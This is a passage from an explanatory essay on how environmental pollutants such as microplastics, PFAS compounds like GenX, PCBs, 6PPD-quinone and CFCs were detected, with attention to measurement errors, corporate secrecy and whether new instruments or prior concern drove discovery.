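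Some of the criticism goes too far. In their accepted manuscript, Monikh and his co-authors say that the study reported no procedural blanks, but the study's supplement describes one for part of the procedure. The abstract of the published version, *Challenges in studying microplastics in human brain*, refers more moderately to "limited contamination controls". Monikh and his co-authors also calculate that a gram of brain would have to hold about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ polyethylene flakes, which they consider physically implausible. The number is so large mainly because they assume very small flakes. Even at their figure of 6,000 micrograms per gram, which is higher than the study's median for all plastics combined, the flakes would fill less than 1% of the tissue's volume.

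Their suggestion that growing obesity explains the rise between 2016 and 2024, by putting more fat into brains and livers, is also weak. The median for liver quadrupled in those eight years, and it is hard to believe that liver fat did the same. Storage may be a better explanation. The 2016 samples had spent seven or eight years in formalin and the 2024 samples only a few months, which could have changed how much fat survived digestion. The New Mexico group instead treats the difference in storage time as evidence against contamination from the containers, which should have left more plastic in the older samples.

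Campen, West and colleagues (2025) responded that December in *Nature Medicine* with *Reply to: Challenges in studying microplastics in human brain*. They had argued in their original paper that potassium hydroxide breaks down fats and that the centrifuge then separates out the solids. Another method has provided some support. Elaine Bearer, a neuropathologist at the same university, had found brown deposits in the brains of two people with dementia but couldn't identify them. Dalton (2025), in *A Conversation with Elaine Bearer, Neuropathologist*, reports that she developed a microscopy technique that confirmed they were plastic. Even if she is right, her result shows that some plastic was present but doesn't confirm the reported amounts.

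### False positives from gloves

Chemists at the University of Michigan who were measuring microplastics in outdoor air eventually traced a different error to their laboratory gloves. They had avoided plastic equipment, worn non-plastic clothing and prepared their samples in a special chamber, but they still counted over 1,000 times more plastic than earlier studies had reported, according to their account in Genetic Literacy Project's *Microplastic scare claims take another turn* (2026).

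Manufacturers coat disposable gloves with stearates, soap-like salts that help the gloves peel off their moulds. Stearates aren't plastic, but their infrared and Raman spectra resemble those of some plastics. Raman spectroscopy identifies a material from the way it scatters light. For *Avoiding and reducing microplastic false positives from dry glove contact*, Clough, Ochoa Rivera and colleagues (2026) pressed dry gloves against surfaces and analysed the residue. Ordinary nitrile and latex gloves produced on average 2,000 microplastic false positives per square millimetre, and nitrile cleanroom gloves about 100. The team also published reference spectra for stearates and a way to correct existing data.

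Scientists wear gloves partly to keep contamination out, so gloves may have affected measurements in careful laboratories too. The Michigan group looked for an error because its result was so far from earlier ones. A result only two or three times too high might have seemed normal. The study doesn't show that gloves affected the brain measurements, which relied mainly on pyrolysis.

### Why a more sensitive instrument can mislead

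A more sensitive detector responds more strongly to the target substance, but usually also to anything that resembles it. Suppose a method responds to leftover tissue one-thousandth as strongly as to the same mass of polyethylene. A gram of brain that leaves 82 milligrams of residue will read as 82 micrograms of polyethylene, even if it contains none. If the detection limit is 200 micrograms per gram, the chemist will report nothing. If a better detector lowers the limit to 20, every such brain will test positive. The better detector could also pick up 50 micrograms of real polyethylene that the old one would have missed, but the chemist couldn't tell from the reading alone whether the signal came from polyethylene or leftover tissue.

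Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the false signal appears every time. The chemist has to improve selectivity by removing more of the fat or measuring a fragment that only polyethylene produces. This can reduce sensitivity, as it did in Hansen's method for PFOS.

Leftover tissue could explain all the polyethylene measured in the New Mexico brains only if it produced about 4–5% as much signal as an equal mass of polyethylene. A laboratory could test this by putting plastic-free fatty tissue through the whole procedure.

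### Where the dispute stands

By August 2026 the dispute was still unsettled. In an interview in *How Reliable Are Microplastics Data in Human Samples?* (Strachan, 2026), Monikh said that the field still needed validated standard protocols and certified reference materials. Researchers who take the health risk seriously also want better measurements. *The human microplastic burden and brain health*, a perspective article that calls for ways to remove plastic from the body, lists validated and reproducible measurements in brain tissue as its first priority.

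The reported amounts are probably too high, given the large residue and the effect of benzene, but nobody has shown by how much. Critics have not shown that the brain contains no plastic, either. A blind comparison could reduce the uncertainty. Several laboratories would test portions of the same brain tissue, some with a known amount of polyethylene added, along with plastic-free fatty tissue as a control.

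## Can outsiders detect a substance whose identity its maker keeps secret?

Chemists need a sample of a substance to calibrate an instrument for it or measure recovery. A laboratory can buy lead or PFOS for this purpose. But when a company introduces a new compound and keeps its structure confidential, outside chemists may not know what to buy, and the company may hold the only supply.

### Compounds that are not on the list

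Hansen's method for PFOS is a targeted analysis. Because its mass filters are set for PFOS, a different PFAS in the same blood will not appear in the results, however much of it there is. To add a compound to the method, a laboratory has to know the compound's mass and the mass of one of its fragments. It also needs a pure sample of the compound, called a standard, to learn when the compound leaves the column and how strong a signal a given amount produces.

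The lists of PFAS that laboratories test for are short compared with the number of compounds in the family. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection tested 157 soil samples from all 21 of the state's counties for 40 PFAS, and every concentration was below its interim soil standards. *LC-MS screening of poly- and perfluoroalkyl substances in contaminated soil* (Bugsel and Zwiener, 2020) puts the whole family at more than 4,700 compounds, so the survey gives no information about the other 99%.

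Lists also go out of date as manufacturers change their products. In soil collected in Shanghai in 2017, a chlorinated replacement for PFOS was nearly twice as abundant as PFOS, according to *Tracking the Spread of PFAS and EOF in Shanghai Soils*, published in December 2025.

In the United States, eight manufacturers agreed to phase out PFOA and similar compounds by 2015. *Identification of Novel Perfluoroalkyl Ether Carboxylic Acids (PFECAs) and Sulfonic Acids (PFESAs)* (Strynar, Dagnino and colleagues, 2015) explains that a company typically describes a replacement's structure and toxicity to the regulator before producing it on a large scale, but the regulator can't share this confidential business information with researchers. 3M did publish a paper on one of its replacements, ADONA, but as far as Strynar's team knew, the company had not made a standard available.

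### Working out a formula from an exact mass

Most of Strynar's team worked at an EPA research laboratory. The EPA receives such filings, but the team identified the replacements by analyzing river water. Earlier surveys had found high levels of older PFAS in the Cape Fear River near Fayetteville, North Carolina, where a factory made fluorochemicals. In the summer of 2012, the team collected nine samples from the main river and others from its tributaries, working from banks and bridges.

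The team used non-target analysis, in which chemists record signals across a wide range of masses and decide afterwards which ones to investigate. Their time-of-flight mass spectrometer measures how long ions take to travel down a tube. Heavier ions take longer, so the timing gives their mass to within a few parts per million. Software picked out the 100 strongest signals in each sample, and the team excluded compounds that also appeared in the blanks. They found 77 signals in a sample from downstream of the suspected source that were absent from one taken upstream.

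Of these, 69 had a mass slightly below a whole number, which is typical of PFAS. A hydrogen atom weighs 1.0078 units, so compounds rich in hydrogen weigh slightly more than a whole number. Fluorine weighs 18.9984 and oxygen 15.9949, so compounds rich in them weigh slightly less.

Two of the larger peaks, at 658.9462 and 680.9256, came off the column together. They differed by about 21.98, which is the difference between a sodium ion and a proton. The team realised that both were pairs of the same molecule, one held together by a proton and the other by sodium. The lighter pair had the mass of two molecules minus one proton, so:

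**mass of one molecule = (658.9462 + 1.0073) ÷ 2 = 329.9768**

The same calculation for the sodium pair gives 329.9755. Many formulas have a mass of about 330, and the table compares four of them with the second reading.

| Formula | Exact mass | Difference from 329.9755 |
|---|---|---|
| C₂₀H₂₆O₄ | 330.1831 | 0.2076 |
| C₁₀HF₁₁ | 329.9903 | 0.0148 |
| C₅H₃F₉O₆ | 329.9786 | 0.0031 |
| C₆HF₁₁O₃ | 329.9750 | 0.0005 |

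The readings rule out C₂₀H₂₆O₄ and C₁₀HF₁₁. The sodium pair favours C₆HF₁₁O₃, but the reading from the proton pair lies almost exactly halfway between it and C₅H₃F₉O₆, so mass alone doesn't determine which formula is right. Chemistry favours C₆HF₁₁O₃, because C₅H₃F₉O₆ cannot contain the carbon–oxygen double bond found in a carboxylic acid. The team also raised the instrument's voltage until the molecules broke up, and the fragments fitted an acid with the formula C₆HF₁₁O₃.

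Related compounds provided more evidence. Factories that make PFAS usually produce a mixture of chain lengths, so the team looked for masses that differed by 49.9968, the mass of one carbon and two fluorine atoms. They found a series of six compounds spaced this way, and a series of four spaced 65.9917 apart, the mass of the same group plus an oxygen atom. Two sulfonic acids brought the total to 12 new compounds.

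To confirm C₆HF₁₁O₃, the researchers needed a reference standard. They searched online and found a draft West Virginia order allowing Du Pont to discharge a new compound into the Ohio River. The order listed it only as "C3 dimer acid/salt" but included its registry number, which let them buy some from a chemical supplier. The purchased compound left the column within 0.051 minutes of the one in the river, and their masses differed by 0.0002. The compound was the acid form of GenX, a replacement for PFOA. The researchers could not get standards for the other compounds in either series, or for the sulfonic acids.

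### Tentative identifications

Chemists grade their identifications of compounds from level 1, a match with a pure standard, to level 5, only an exact mass. *Non-Targeted PFAS Suspect Screening and Quantification of Drinking Water Samples*, a 2024 study of the Cape Fear basin, lists 65 signals from PFAS-related compounds. Five reached level 1, all of them older compounds such as PFOA and PFOS, and 44 stayed at level 5.

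Researchers can do much better when reference standards are for sale. *Occurrence, Sources, and Prioritization of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFASs)* (2025) narrowed 414,397 peaks in drinking water from the Yangtze River Delta to 30 PFAS and confirmed 21 of them with standards, including seven new compounds.

Even a correct formula may not identify a compound's structure, because the same atoms can be arranged in different ways. When McCord and Strynar returned to the Cape Fear River, they found 58 distinct compounds with only 37 formulas among them. Software can now predict how a compound without a reference standard would break up in a mass spectrometer, and chemists can compare the predictions with real samples. *Enhanced Environmental PFAS Characterization Using a Virtual High-Resolution Mass Spectral Library* (2026) still classes such matches as tentative, at level 3.

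Non-target analysis also lets chemists search old recordings for compounds they didn't know about at the time, which a targeted method would not have recorded. *Novel PFAS in Alligator Blood Discovered with Non-Targeted Ion Mobility Spectrometry-Mass Spectrometry* (2025) reports that researchers found two new PFAS in alligator blood, then found the same two in stored data from water samples.

### GenX in drinking water

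With a standard for GenX, chemists could measure how much was in drinking water. Sun, Arevalo and colleagues (2016), in *Legacy and Emerging Perfluoroalkyl Substances Are Important Drinking Water Contaminants*, tested the water entering three treatment plants in the Cape Fear basin between June and December 2013. These are the averages in parts per trillion:

| Treatment plant | Older PFAS combined | GenX |
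|---|---|---|
| A, near the headwaters | 355 | not detected |
| B, further downstream | 62 | not detected |
| C, downstream of the factory | 79 | 631 |

A laboratory that tested only for the older compounds would have concluded that plant C's water was much cleaner than plant A's. With GenX included, plant C's water had twice as much PFAS as plant A's. The highest GenX reading at plant C was about 4,500 parts per trillion.

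The plant treated its water with ozone, filters, ultraviolet light and chlorine, but none of these treatments removed a measurable amount of GenX. Three of the other new compounds gave stronger signals than GenX, but without standards Sun and colleagues couldn't convert the signals into concentrations. Equal amounts of two compounds can produce very different signals, so nobody could say which compound was most abundant.

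### Counting the fluorine

A laboratory can estimate how much its list is missing by measuring the total organic fluorine as well. As in Taves's work, the chemist burns the sample and measures fluoride, and so doesn't need a standard for each PFAS. The chemist then works out how much fluorine the named compounds contain:

**unexplained share = 1 − (fluorine in named compounds ÷ total organic fluorine)**

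At plant C, 631 parts per trillion of GenX would contain about 400 parts per trillion of fluorine, and the older PFAS would contain about 50. If GenX had still been unknown, a laboratory able to measure such small amounts of total fluorine would have known that its list of compounds missed about 400 of the 450 parts per trillion, or 89%. The other new compounds would have raised this share further.

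The unexplained share can be very large. *Characterizing the Organohalogen Iceberg* (2023) reports an average of 304 nanograms of organic fluorine per gram of dried sewage sludge, of which the named PFAS accounted for only 2%.

A gap like this doesn't prove that a manufacturer is hiding something. According to *Emerging PFAS*, a review published in September 2026, most of the organic fluorine in soils comes from pesticides that contain a carbon atom bonded to three fluorines, followed by trifluoroacetic acid, a very small fluorinated molecule. Ordinary products that aren't on the usual PFAS lists could therefore explain much of the gap. The total can also be too low, because many laboratories measure only the fluorine that a solvent extracts from the sample.

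Chemists learn more from the organofluorine total when they combine it with other methods. In *Extractable Organofluorine Mass Balance Analysis of Aqueous Film-Forming Foam-Impacted Soils* (2025), Wang, van Hees and colleagues studied soil polluted by firefighting foam. They combined the total with tests for a list of specific compounds and with suspect screening, which searches exact-mass data for compounds already in a database.

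### The New Jersey compounds

Several of the Cape Fear researchers later applied non-target analysis to soil from across New Jersey. In *Nontargeted mass-spectral detection of chloroperfluoropolyether carboxylates in New Jersey soils*, Washington, Rosal and colleagues (2020) tentatively identified ten compounds containing chlorine, fluorine and oxygen. Every sample contained at least three of them. The lighter compounds had spread further than the heavier ones, and the most widespread also appeared in a New Hampshire sample the team already had. The team inferred that wind had carried the compounds from an industrial source.

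Concentrations of the compounds fell with distance from the chemical company Solvay's plant in West Deptford, according to The Intercept (2020). This is good evidence of where the compounds came from, but it doesn't show whether they are harmful. In November 2020, The Intercept reported that Solvay had given New Jersey studies showing that the compounds were toxic, but had forbidden the state to share the details because they were confidential business information. New Jersey sued the company on 10 November.

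The state and the EPA later released documents showing that the compounds were toxic to laboratory animals and people, stayed in the body for years and were present in the blood of workers at two Solvay plants, according to SEJ's *Contaminants in New Jersey Soil and Water Are Toxic, Documents Reveal*. The public version of New Jersey's scientific case for a groundwater limit, *Interim Specific Ground Water Quality Criterion for Chloroperfluoropolyether Carboxylates* (Post, 2021), still left out confidential business information. A fact sheet from the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (2021) says that some private wells near the plant contained an estimated several hundred parts per trillion, and that the department had found no figures for worldwide production or use of the compounds.

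### The case for and against secrecy

In *Filling gaps in science exposes gaps in chemical regulation* (2020), the legal scholars Wagner and Gold tried to trace the New Jersey compounds through the regulatory system and found more questions than answers. They argue that the system gives the public little reason to trust that a substitute is safer than the chemical it replaces. In *Legal Obstacles to Toxic Chemical Research* (2022), they point out that the United States chose in the 1970s to regulate most industrial chemicals after problems appear, without requiring a full risk assessment first. Such a system depends on researchers to find the problems, but the law leaves them short of chemical standards and limits their access to information. The information that exists is scattered within and between government agencies.

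Manufacturers have reasons for confidentiality. A competitor that learns the structure of a new compound can copy it without paying for the research. Companies also spend millions of dollars on safety studies, and a rival might use a published study to get its own product approved.

The argument that secrecy prevents copying is weaker once a compound is in a river, because a competitor can buy the same spectrometer as a government laboratory and probably has a better collection of reference compounds. Secrecy may then hinder public researchers more than rivals. The argument about the cost of safety studies is stronger, but it could justify paying the company that did the studies, or limiting how competitors use the results, instead of hiding from residents what is in their water.

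Regulators can reject confidentiality claims, but they have been slow to rule on them. The EPA announced its first set of decisions three and a half years after Congress revised the law in 2016, according to Denison's 2020 post for the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*.

### What outsiders could get without permission

| Pollutant | Samples | Instrument | Pure substance for comparison |
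|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Air from a coast or a ship | Lovelock's own detector | A commercial gas with a known formula |
| Lead | Seawater, snow and polar ice | Mass spectrometer and a purpose-built clean laboratory | Lead, a common element |
| PFOS in blood | Plasma from blood banks | Furnace, fluoride electrode and a colleague's NMR machine | PFOA only; 3M had PFOS |
| GenX | River water | Commercial mass spectrometer | On sale, once a public document gave the registry number |
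| New Jersey compounds | Soil | Mass spectrometer | Identification still tentative in 2020 |

Scientists in these cases never needed the manufacturer's permission to collect a sample, because the pollutant had already left the factory, though they sometimes needed help from others, such as the American base in Greenland and the blood banks. The developer of a closed AI model, however, controls what outsiders can examine.

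Instruments became easier to get. Lovelock and Patterson had to build much of their own equipment, but Strynar's team used a commercial spectrometer, with support from its manufacturer.

Pure standards were harder to obtain for the fluorinated compounds than for CFC-11 or lead. Guy and Taves compared their spectrum only with that of PFOA, and 3M did not disclose its own match to PFOS. A manufacturer could remove this obstacle by giving independent laboratories a few milligrams of each new compound. It could keep its manufacturing process secret, but any competent laboratory could work out the compound's structure from the sample.

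## Did the instruments come before the concern?

The histories of CFCs, lead and PFAS seem to show that new instruments, and not new worries, reveal hidden pollution. That could mean three different things:

- The instrument was necessary, so nobody could have found the pollutant without it.
- The instrument was available before anyone suspected this particular hazard.
- The arrival of the instrument caused the search.

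Even if people build an instrument because they are already worried, it may still be necessary, and an instrument that has existed for years may have nothing to do with why they start looking.

| | CFCs | Lead | PFAS in blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was being sought | The source of summer haze in Ireland | The age of rocks and the Earth, then the history of the continents | The true level of fluoride in serum |
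| What was new in the method | A detector extremely sensitive to some chlorine compounds | Very low contamination, combined with isotope dilution | Comparing burned and unburned serum |
| Prior worry | Dirty air, but not CFCs | Lead poisoning, but not lead in the whole ocean and polar snow | Fluoridated water, but not fluorocarbons |
| Necessary? | Yes, for measuring clean air | Yes, but the cleanliness mattered as much as the spectrometer | The comparison was, but not the newest equipment |
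| Available before anyone suspected the hazard? | Yes, by 14 years | Only for the worldwide spread | Yes |
| Did its arrival cause the search? | No, though it probably influenced the choice of gas | Partly | No |

The case that an instrument was necessary is strongest for the electron capture detector, because clean air held only about 50 parts per trillion of CFC-11. A chemist could have suspected this result without a detector, since production through 1970 could have put about 54 parts per trillion into the air if nothing destroyed the gas. But only a measurement could show whether that assumption was right.

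The detector had existed since 1960, but only the haze gave Lovelock a reason to try it on Irish air.

Measuring lead accurately required clean procedures as well as good spectrometers. Patterson had to find stray lead before he could remove it, so developing the method and discovering the contamination were partly the same work. By the mid-1960s he was deliberately looking for pollution in Greenland, and most of the improvement in his blanks came after that. His concern grew out of his methods and then led him to improve them.

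The worry about fluoride came before Taves's discovery. Travis reports that since the late 1950s Taves had wanted to know how fluoridated water affected people with kidney disease, and needed a way to measure very low levels of fluoride in serum. Armstrong and Singer were developing a method, and around 1960 Taves went to a meeting in San Francisco to ask Armstrong about it. They argued for about an hour. Taves found it worrying that fluoridation made a large difference to tooth decay but none to Armstrong's serum readings.

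Taves made his discovery by asking whether two conflicting values could both be right, and this reasoning mattered more than his equipment. Chemists had been burning biological samples to measure fluoride since the late 1930s. Singer and Armstrong's 1959 method needed only a dye and an ordinary spectrophotometer to measure the fluoride released by burning, which almost certainly included fluorine from organic compounds. When Taves investigated the discrepancy in 1968, a fluoride electrode and a fluorescent reagent gave closely matching results, so the electrode was convenient but not essential.

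Like Patterson with his zircons, Lovelock and Taves each had a reason to expect a different reading from the one he got. Lovelock expected Atlantic air to be clean, and Taves thought serum fluoride should vary with intake.

### *Silent Spring*

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about the damage pesticides do to wildlife, made many people worry about chemicals in the environment. Lovelock, who invented the electron capture detector, is among those who credit it with making the book possible. In *How I invented the electron capture detector*, an interview recorded in 2001, he says that scientists used it to find pesticides in Antarctic penguins and in the milk of nursing mothers in Finland. He calls this the "base data" that enabled Carson to write the book.

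Ettre and Morris reject a similar claim in the New York Times. Carson's more than 500 references show that she relied on investigations from the 1950s that used other techniques. The dates also make Lovelock's version unlikely. The first two papers Ettre and Morris cite on using the detector for pesticide residues, one from Shell and one from the US Food and Drug Administration, date from August and October 1961. Major instrument companies started selling the detector only around the end of that year. *Detecting chlorinated hydrocarbon residues* (2012) adds that Carson did not discuss how chemists could routinely identify the residues, and that she probably did not know the new instruments existed.

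Carson didn't need the new instruments. Older methods could already measure pesticides in soil and plants, and people could see dead birds without any instrument. The detector was more useful for showing how far the residues had spread. Ettre and Morris call its later results "infallible proof" that Carson was right, but that goes too far, because finding residues doesn't prove that they caused harm.

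The detector did encourage people to look for pesticides, partly through advertising. At first its makers were unsure what customers would use it for. It was delicate, and buyers needed a special licence for the radioactive source. In the summer of 1962 the cover of one manufacturer's magazine showed the peak produced by a tiny trace of pesticide, with the headline "Have you ever seen a picogram?" Another company's advertisement showed five pesticides in an extract from an earthworm. But these companies were selling to people who already had reasons to measure pesticides. Much of the early work on the instruments took place in the chemical industry, at Dow and Shell, in the mid-1950s.

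### PCBs in a search for DDT

Worry about one chemical can lead to the discovery of another. In the 1960s the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen was analysing samples for DDT when unknown substances appeared on his charts, according to Stockholm University's *In Memoriam*. He used mass spectrometry to identify them as polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of widely used industrial chemicals. New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (1966) states that he had found PCBs in some 200 pike from different parts of Sweden, in a dead eagle, and in his own, his wife's and his baby daughter's hair.

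Jensen's case supports the idea that instruments come before concern only if we look at PCBs alone. He had the samples because of DDT, so concern about chlorine compounds in wildlife came first.

Jensen's discovery also cast doubt on some measurements of pesticides. *Identification of polychlorinated biphenyls in two bald eagles* (1970) warns that PCBs made it "extremely unreliable" to identify pesticides by gas chromatography without first separating the two groups. A chemist who expected only pesticides could easily have mistaken a PCB peak for a pesticide. Jensen might have made the same mistake, or ignored the extra peaks, if he hadn't wanted to know what they were.

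### Dead salmon and sick people

Sometimes people notice a harm long before chemists identify its cause. Scientists began systematically recording deaths of adult coho salmon in urban streams of the Pacific Northwest in the 1990s, according to *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon*. The fish died after storms, before they could spawn, and in the worst-affected watersheds over 90% could die in a year. Slides by Kolodziej, Tian and colleagues (2021) list the suspected causes that researchers had ruled out, including pathogens, metals and pesticides. The deaths were linked to traffic, and the water resembled water in which tyre particles had soaked.

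Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A ubiquitous tire rubber–derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon*, describe how they found the poison. They soaked particles from nine tyres in water and exposed young coho to it for 24 hours. It killed 98.5% of the 135 fish. A high-resolution mass spectrometer typically registered more than 2,000 chemical signals in this water, but couldn't show which of them came from the poison. The team therefore used the fish as well:

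1. They separated the mixture into portions, exposed fish to each, and kept the portions that killed them. After several rounds, one lethal portion remained, with about 300 signals.
2. They identified 11 compounds in it and tested them on fish at higher concentrations. None was lethal.
3. They ran the toxic mixture separately through three columns with different coatings, each of which divided it up differently. Only seven signals appeared in the lethal portion from every column, and one compound, with the formula C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂, was by far the strongest.
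4. Chemical databases listed over 15,000 structures with this formula, but none of the fragments that software predicted for them matched. The team guessed that the compound had formed from another one by gaining oxygen and losing hydrogen.
5. They searched for related formulas and found 6PPD, or C₁₈H₂₄N₂, which manufacturers add to tyres to protect the rubber from ozone. When they exposed 6PPD to ozone in the laboratory, it produced the unknown compound, now called 6PPD-quinone. This killed coho in less than five hours.

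The team then rechecked stored water extracts and found the compound in all 16 road runoff samples from the Seattle region. The spectrometer was essential for identifying it, but the team was searching because fish had been dying for decades.

This approach worked because coho die quickly and conspicuously. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, a review, says that zebrafish and fathead minnows, which regulators commonly use to test chemicals, are at least a hundred times less sensitive. Ordinary safety tests could therefore have missed the danger. The review compares the coho to vultures, which were also conspicuous and extremely sensitive to a chemical, the drug diclofenac.

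Minamata disease also began with visible harm. In the 1950s, people in the Japanese city of Minamata developed severe nervous system damage, and local cats had similar symptoms. Investigators eventually traced the disease to fish and shellfish contaminated with methylmercury from a chemical factory's waste.

People are much less likely to notice harm that is slow, mild or the same everywhere. If everybody carries a pollutant, there is no unexposed group whose better health would reveal the effect. CFC-11 in the lower atmosphere didn't make anyone ill. In such cases a measurement may have to come before the concern.

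### The ozone hole

Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole with an old instrument. The Dobson spectrophotometer, which measures ozone from the ground, had been the standard since the 1930s, according to the British Antarctic Survey. The Survey's scientists had monitored Antarctic ozone since 1957–58, well before anyone worried about CFCs. In May 1985 they announced that spring ozone had been falling since the mid-1970s, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. The instrument's age helped, because the scientists had used the same make throughout and could be confident that the atmosphere had changed and not their way of measuring it.

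NASA had much newer instruments in orbit. Two accounts correct the usual story that its computers threw away the low values and nobody noticed until the British paper appeared. They are *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), by Bhartia and McPeters, who worked for NASA, and *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt.

The satellites measured ultraviolet light, and software converted the readings into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, whose total ozone ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (One hundred units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure.) The software could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them. Schmidt gives the lower cut-off as 180 units.

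When NASA processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, the software flagged a large part of the Antarctic readings. Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours. The team first suspected the ageing satellite, ruled that out, and compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station's values were normal, at about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's. But they were wrong, because somebody had read the wrong channels on the station's instrument. New data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984, and in December the team submitted a summary to a conference. The British paper came out five months later.

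Scientists were already concerned about CFCs and ozone by then, but their models predicted a fall in total ozone of only about 1% per decade, with the first clear signs some 40 kilometres up. Nobody had expected a large seasonal loss over one continent, and the standard profiles included no such atmosphere. A newer instrument can therefore be worse at revealing a surprise if its software depends on what people have seen before. The satellites still helped, because the first NASA map, shown in August 1985, revealed that the loss extended across the continent, which the British could not measure from their stations.

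### Who was in a position to notice?

The British scientists and NASA could have helped each other earlier. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin of the British team wrote to a NASA centre about ozone readings of around 200 units and asked whether satellite data could confirm them. The centre had little to do with the satellite instruments, and there is no record that his question reached the people who worked on them. Those people could not have answered immediately, because their data processing was about nine months behind. The British readings were not in the international archive that NASA used for checking. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, also reported unusually low ozone at a conference in 1984, but attracted little notice.

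Schmidt blames poor communication between groups of researchers who worked separately. Joseph Farman, the lead author of the British paper, was harsher in an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article. He complained that NASA would spend millions on a satellite but not pay one person's salary to look at the data, and he said that nobody was looking at what the software had flagged. The conference summary of December 1984 is evidence against that second claim. But he was right that one group could have a reading without knowing that another group needed it.

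Institutions also influence which questions people can pursue. In 1959 Taves applied to work on fluoride under Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, and received no reply. Travis suggests that Hodge may not have replied because he supported fluoridation, which Taves had questioned. Taves joined another Rochester department to study bone instead. Although techniques for measuring fluoride already existed, he was free to return to the subject only after he finished his doctorate in 1963.

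Lovelock had more freedom. He recalls that his institute had little money for equipment but excellent workshops, and expected its scientists to make their own apparatus. As a result, he says, its equipment was about five years ahead of anything on the market. Scientists elsewhere had to wait until a company sold the same instruments.

### Instruments that found nothing

These cases can't show how often a new instrument reveals a hazard, because they all ended in a discovery. Suppose chemists introduce 200 new instruments and ten of them reveal an unexpected pollutant. A historian who studies only those ten will find a new instrument behind every discovery, but won't learn from them that the other 190 revealed none.

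Timing can also mislead. Gas chromatography, the argon detector and the electron capture detector all appeared within about a decade, so almost any pollutant chemists found in the 1960s would have followed some new instrument, whether or not the instrument helped them find it. A fairer test would list every new method from a given period, including forgotten ones, and count the discoveries made with each over the next 20 years.

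We know of some missed opportunities, usually because somebody made the discovery later. Lovelock's draught meter responded to halocarbons around 1948, but nobody was interested. A NASA satellite launched in 1970 occasionally recorded lower ozone over Antarctica than anywhere else in the world, but scientists couldn't tell whether this was real or a measurement error. These examples, along with the serum that Singer and Armstrong burned in 1959, are evidence that a new instrument isn't enough to start a search.

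Cases in which harm came first have the same bias. If people or animals fall ill and nobody ever finds the chemical responsible, the illness doesn't appear in a history of pollutants. The salmon deaths went unexplained for decades, until Tian and colleagues identified 6PPD-quinone as the cause.

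## What had to be added to a measurement before anyone acted?

When Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air of both hemispheres, hardly anyone was alarmed. He saw no hazard in it, and some scientists hoped to use it to track the movement of air. Nobody had a reason to restrict the gas until someone worked out where it ended up and what it could do there. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland did this mostly by calculation, and published their argument in June 1974.

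### How an unreactive gas could destroy ozone

Molina and Rowland first looked for a sink, a process that would remove CFC-11 from the lower atmosphere. Rowland describes three sinks that remove most gases. Coloured gases absorb visible light and break apart, gases such as hydrogen chloride dissolve in rain, and almost all compounds with carbon–hydrogen bonds oxidise. CFC-11 is colourless, hardly dissolves in water and contains no hydrogen, so none of these sinks removes it. The few available measurements gave no sign that the ocean was absorbing much of it either.

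That left ultraviolet light as the way CFCs could break down. CFC-11 absorbs wavelengths shorter than about 220 nanometres, which oxygen and ozone block before they reach the lower atmosphere. A molecule must rise to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, before this light can break it apart. At the very top of the atmosphere, a molecule would last a few weeks at most. But only a tiny fraction of the gas is high enough at any time, so Molina and Rowland estimated average lifetimes of 40 to 150 years for CFC-11 and CFC-12.

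The light splits off a chlorine atom, which almost always reacts with ozone (O₃):

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine atom to repeat the cycle. Sometimes chlorine takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which interrupts the cycle until another reaction releases the chlorine. The cycle ends permanently only when the chlorine drifts back down and is removed in the lower atmosphere. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules.

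Even a small proportion of CFCs mattered because a single chlorine atom could destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone makes up about 300,000 parts per trillion of the whole atmosphere, and in 1971 CFC-11 made up about 60, so there were about 5,000 ozone molecules for each molecule of CFC-11. The ozone would not all disappear, because sunlight keeps making more and CFCs release their chlorine over decades.

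Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already discovered the chlorine cycle in 1973, while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Molina and Rowland showed that CFCs would supply it with chlorine, and estimated how much. In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFC production at the current rate. If production stayed constant, the amount would grow until as much broke down each year as factories made:

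**eventual amount = yearly production × average lifetime**

If CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, it would eventually hold 8 to 30 times as much of them as it did in 1974. Molina and Rowland estimated 10 to 30 times. CFCs would then release chlorine atoms at about the same rate as a proposed fleet of high-flying aircraft would release nitric oxide molecules. Nitric oxide destroys ozone in a similar cycle, and other scientists had calculated that the aircraft would reduce total ozone by 6%.

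The two chemists also warned that CFCs rise slowly, so any damage would keep growing for some time after people noticed it. This was a strong argument for acting before anyone could measure a loss.

### What the manufacturers disputed

CFC manufacturers objected that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. They also argued that natural sources already put plenty of chlorine into the air, and that an unknown sink might be removing CFCs lower in the atmosphere. Du Pont promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard from ozone depletion. In 1988, it announced that it would stop.

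The argument about natural chlorine was weak. Most of that chlorine is in sea salt or hydrogen chloride, which rain washes out of the lower atmosphere, although a large volcanic eruption can send some into the stratosphere. The possibility of an unknown sink was more serious, because even a slow one would matter. Suppose ultraviolet light alone would give CFC-11 a lifetime of 50 years, and an undiscovered sink alone would also give it 50. The rates of removal add up:

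**1 ÷ lifetime = 1/50 + 1/50 = 1/25**

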